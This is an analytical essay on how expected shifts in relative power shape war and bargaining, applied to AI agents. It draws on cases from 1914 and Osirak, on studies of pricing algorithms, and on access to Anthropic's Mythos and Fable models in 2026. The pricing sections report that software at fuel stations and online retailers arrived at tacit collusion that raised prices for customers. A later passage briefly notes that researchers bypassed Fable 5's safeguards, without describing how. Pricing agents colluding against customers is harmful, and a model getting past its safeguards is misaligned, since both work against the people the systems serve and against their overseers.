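Germany's decision for war in 1914 is the most famous possible case of preventive war. Russia was enlarging its army and extending its western railways, and German generals expected the programme to be largely complete by 1917, so a war in 1914 would come before the balance moved further against them. But in the last days of July, Germany also feared falling behind Russia's mobilisation, which is a pre-emptive motive, and it had promised to support Austria-Hungary. Some historians treat the fear of Russia as central, while others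 emphasise the alliance, domestic politics, or a gamble that the war would stay small. A leader could have had all these reasons at once, so even complete records might not show whether Germany would have held back if Russia had not been growing stronger.

Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981 had a more specific target. The Israeli government argued that the reactor would soon be running, and that bombing it after that could spread radioactive material. This gave Israel a deadline much like the one an agent faces the day before a rival's update. The attack also resembles the earlier example in which a fight destroys the hardware the update was due to run on, since Israel wanted to stop one source of Iraqi power rather than defeat Iraq.

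Some scholars credit the attack with delaying an Iraqi bomb. Others argue that the reactor was poorly suited to making one, and that its destruction led Iraq to put far more people and money into a secret programme. If they are right, the attack hastened the shift it was meant to prevent.

### Shifts that leave no trace

Lists of wars and attacks leave out most of the cases that matter for the theory. Chadefaux suggested that a state may forgo an arms programme if it expects the programme to provoke an attack. Debs and Monteiro make this idea central to *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War*. In their model, peace always prevails if rivals can see a state's military investments perfectly.

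Suppose 100 states could each start a weapons programme, and 60 of them would be attacked by a neighbour if they did. If neighbours can see every programme, those 60 states never start. The other 40 build their weapons, and nobody attacks them. A researcher who saw 40 programmes and no attacks might conclude that power shifts are harmless, even though the threat of attack deterred 60 states.

When states can hide what they are building, rivals may attack on suspicion, and the record can then mislead in the opposite direction. Debs and Monteiro find that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely states are to launch them against targets that are not arming. Anyone who looked for a power shift behind such a war would find none, and might wrongly conclude that fear of one played no part.

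Successful bargains are also easy to overlook. Britain gave way to the United States in several disputes around 1900 and the two never fought, so one of the largest power shifts in modern history doesn't appear in lists of wars. Fuhrmann and Kreps reduce the problem by including attacks that governments considered and rejected, but they can't include how governments would have responded to programmes that others were too afraid to start.

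The evidence from states is most useful for studying foresight in AI agents, because it concerns parties that acted on a forecast. In other respects, the circumstances of states are far from those of AI agents. A war can remove a rival for good, and no court compensates the loser, whereas a supplier that breaks off talks with a café chain may be negotiating with it again next month.

### Petrol stations that upgraded at different times

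Evidence from pricing software, by contrast, involves automated agents in ordinary commerce but includes little information about what anyone expected. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations, which must report every price change to a public authority in real time. Pricing software that learns from past prices and sales became widely available in Germany in 2017. According to its developers, most buyers let it set prices without human intervention.

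No list of buyers exists, so Assad and colleagues inferred who had upgraded from sudden changes in behaviour. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the team, describe the four signs in a summary of the work:

- how many times a day a station changed its prices;
- how fast it responded to competitors;
- how it responded to changes in the oil price;
- how it responded to the local weather.

A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these changed abruptly within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

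Stations that adopted the software might have earned more anyway, perhaps because they had better managers. The team therefore relied on differences between brands. A station is more likely to adopt when its brand's head office supports the software, and head office presumably doesn't base that decision on conditions at that one station. On this basis, adoption raised a station's margin (its price minus fuel costs and taxes) by about 15%.

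In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them upgraded, and were then almost 40% higher than in areas where none did. When only one station upgraded, the area's average margin didn't change, but that station could still have gained as much as its neighbour lost.

An earlier version of the study, from 2021, shows that after both stations in an area had adopted the software, each was more likely to respond to a price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. The more expensive station also became less likely to undercut the cheaper one. Margins began to rise only about a year after both had adopted the software.

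A made-up example shows why quick matching discourages price cuts. Two stations each sell 500 litres an hour at a margin of 10 cents a litre and earn €50 an hour. If one cuts its price by 2 cents, it sells 800 litres an hour at a margin of 8 cents and earns €64 an hour until the other matches the cut. Each then sells 500 litres an hour again and earns €40.

- If the other station takes two hours to respond, the cut brings in 2 × 14 − 1 × 10 = €18 extra.
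- If it responds in 15 minutes, the cut loses 2.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 14 = €24.

The upgrade therefore changes what a sensible rival does, even though nobody has threatened it or made an agreement with it.

Speed is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In the 2021 version, average response times fell only modestly, from 64 minutes to 54, at the stations where they changed abruptly. The year's delay suggests that the programs, or the people supervising them, gradually learned that undercutting was unprofitable. Assad and colleagues know of no direct evidence that any software company or petrol brand behaved anti-competitively.

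The stations became better equipped to hurt each other, yet they earned higher profits at their customers' expense. Someone working from a theory of conflict would not think to look for this result. In Hammond and colleagues' terms, the danger was collusion, which can occur without the firms communicating.

The 2021 version covers nearly 1,300 areas with exactly two stations. Neither station adopted in 780 of them, only one did in 390, and in 69 one adopted and the other followed later. Those 69 areas are the closest match in the data to a temporary lead. A station there that knew about its neighbour's purchase could have expected a tougher competitor, but the data don't show whether any station knew.

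The method of finding adopters would also make such foresight hard to detect. If a station began changing its prices more often because it expected a neighbour to upgrade, the test might count that station as an adopter. Stations that react after a neighbour's upgrade don't seem to be miscounted often, since so many areas have only one apparent adopter, but a reaction beforehand could still be mistaken for an early purchase.

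### Fast and slow online shops

Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, studied sellers with lasting differences in technology. They recorded hourly prices for allergy medicines at five large US online retailers from April 2018 to October 2019. The table compares prices for identical products.

| Retailer | How often it can change prices | Average price compared with retailer A |
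|---|---|---|
| A | Within the hour | – |
| B | Within the hour | 7% higher |
| C | Once a day | 10% higher |
| D | Once a week | 28% higher |
| E | Once a week | 33% higher |

The fast retailers seemed to respond to the slow ones' price changes. In the 72 hours after retailer D changed a product's price, A changed its own price for that product 13% more often than it otherwise would have, and B did so 34% more often. Brown and MacKay compared weeks when D changed a price with weeks when it could have but didn't, which makes it less likely that an event affecting all the retailers explains the increase.

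In their model, a fast competitor pushes prices up, though one might expect the opposite. Suppose two sellers have no costs, and each sells 12 − 3 × (its own price) + 2 × (the other's price) units. If both choose at the same moment, each charges $3 and earns $27. Now let one seller respond to whatever price the other has posted. Its best response is $2 plus a third of the slower seller's price. The slower seller can work out that each extra dollar it charges will lead the faster one to charge about 33 cents more, so it raises its price to $3.43. The faster seller then charges $3.14. The slower seller earns about $27.40 and the faster one about $29.60.

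The slower seller falls behind its rival yet earns slightly more than before. If it bought equally fast software and both sellers again set prices simultaneously, it would earn only 27. In this example, losing relative capability gives the slower seller no reason to end the relationship or even to catch up. Both sellers' gains come from customers, who pay higher prices. In Brown and MacKay's simulation of the five retailers, average prices are 5% higher and profits 10% higher than if all five set prices simultaneously.

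The software matters partly because it serves as a short-term commitment. A retailer rewrites its pricing rules less often than the rules change its prices, so between rewrites its competitors can rely on how it will respond. This kind of upgrade therefore makes a firm's behaviour easier to predict, whereas greater strength in the bargaining examples made an agent's promises harder to believe.

The price differences might have other causes, since a shop with low costs might also invest in fast software. The study also describes agents of unequal but fixed capability, because no shop upgraded during it in a way that Brown and MacKay could compare before and after. The petrol stations do provide evidence of change over time. But firms in both markets set prices for the public and never have to agree with each other. A purchasing agent and a supplier's agent can refuse to deal, so an agent whose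 relative capability is declining has an option that a petrol station doesn't have.

### Who could use the strongest models in 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* that it would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, so the company gave it to selected organisations to secure important software. Access changed several times over the next three months.

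| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Roughly 50 organisations can use Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | About 150 more, in over 15 countries, become eligible |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public, and gives the less restricted Mythos 5 to a few partners |
| 12 June | Anthropic withdraws both new models from all customers |
| 26 June | The US government allows Mythos 5 to return to some US organisations |
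| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The size of the first group's advantage in April is open to question. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped* (2026), the research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests, mostly of the ability to exploit known flaws. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of three to thirteen months, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of one to five. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the UK's AI Security Institute also found a clear improvement over earlier models, especially in simulated attacks with many steps.

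Evidence on finding new flaws is weaker. The number of serious flaws publicly recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview, so Epoch AI could not tell how much of the increase came from a better model rather than a larger search. When the maintainers of curl, which is heavily checked software, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

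Others thought Mythos had already lost its lead. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported in May that outside tests suggested a specialised OpenAI model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was just as powerful as Mythos. Epoch AI traces some similar judgements about GPT-5.5 to a mix-up between two versions of Mythos Preview. Some tests had used an early version, which was close to GPT-5.5, instead of the much stronger one that organisations received in April. Other tests were too easy to show a difference between the two models.

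In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. Organisations that defend software could therefore expect attackers to gain on them, so they looked for weaknesses while they still had a head start. By June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and checking and repairing them had become slower than finding them.

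So foresight may lead a declining party to prepare itself instead of attacking, an option the three-round bargaining example left out. It is unclear how much foresight contributed, because the partners received a warning and free use of a new tool at the same time. They might have used the tool just as eagerly if no one had expected attackers to catch up.

Anthropic unexpectedly withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and barred every foreign national from using the models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Kahn (2026) reported that night, in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, that the company had disabled the models for everyone, because it could not reliably check users' nationality right away.

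The reasons for the restrictions are disputed. The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says that less capable models could find the same flaws, and that the method exposed no ability unique to its strongest models. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, Sobhan reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

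If the café chain's purchasing agent had run on Fable 5, it would have lost that model overnight, while a supplier's agent on another company's model would have kept its full ability. The chain could have switched to an older Anthropic model, which the order did not affect. Neither side would have had a chance to change its terms beforehand.

The model returned in July with a new filter, trained by Anthropic, that blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless programming requests. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8, so an agent using "Fable 5" might be stronger or weaker from one request to the next, and weaker at some tasks in July than in early June.

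Anthropic's announcement of 30 June included something closer to a publicly foreseen change in relative capability between agents. Subscribers on several plans could use Fable 5 for up to half of their weekly allowance until 7 July, and would have to pay extra for it after that. Anyone negotiating with such a subscriber's agent could have guessed that the owner might soon switch it to a cheaper model. But they would have needed to know which model the agent used, and a week is short for a business deal.

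All these events changed who held a capability. None of the published accounts describes two agents bargaining before and after such a change, or either agent altering its terms because it expected the change.

### Records that would show the effect directly

Companies that deploy agents could collect that evidence, probably without much new technology. They would need to link records of which version of an agent was running on a given day with records of what it agreed to, which they may now keep separately. For the café chain and its supplier, the entries might look like this.

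| Record | Example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version of each agent | Model, tools, permissions, budget and safety filters on 3 March | A change in the filters looks like a change in strategy |
| What each side knew about updates, and when | The supplier reads on 3 March that the chain's model will change on 1 April | A foreseen update looks the same as a surprise |
| Every negotiation, including failures | The supplier asks for a two-year contract, and talks collapse | Only successful deals remain, and early refusals disappear |
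| What happened afterwards | The chain demands a new price on 10 April | Nobody can tell whether the updated agent kept its predecessor's promise |

The confusion over the two versions of Mythos Preview shows why a model's name isn't enough. The second row is the hardest to fill in because a public announcement shows when a party could have known something, but only messages and notes from its agent or the agent's owner might show that it did know.

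Assad, Clark and colleagues (2022) explain that information about which firms have adopted new pricing software is rarely available. Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to take a census of the software that petrol stations use, partly to learn whether rivals rely on the same program. Whether rivals share a program also matters for negotiating agents, since an update they both receive may not shift their relative power.

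Even with good records, owners would still choose when to upgrade. Those who expect hard negotiations may buy a better model first, which would make it look as if the upgrade had made the negotiations harder. A developer could help by announcing an update for all its customers and randomly choosing half of them to receive it a month early. If suppliers knew their customers' dates, researchers could compare suppliers of the early and late groups in the weeks before the first update. This would isolate the effect of expecting an update, as in the experiment proposed earlier. An update that the developer announced and then postponed would help in the same way.

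The number of negotiations needed depends on the size of the effect. Suppose 20% of negotiations normally fail. If an expected update raised that to 30%, about 290 negotiations in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a rise to 22% with the same probability would take about 6,500 in each group. These figures may be too low, because they assume independent observations, and negotiations by copies of one model are not fully independent.

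Confidentiality is a further obstacle. A full log would reveal the highest price the café chain was willing to pay, so neither side could safely show its log to the other, and an outside body would probably have to compare them. That body would also have to collect the logs before they were deleted. Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention period for customer data with Fable 5, to help it investigate misuse. A promise in a one-year supply contract could fail eleven months after such a record had expired, so the chain would need to have kept its own copy.
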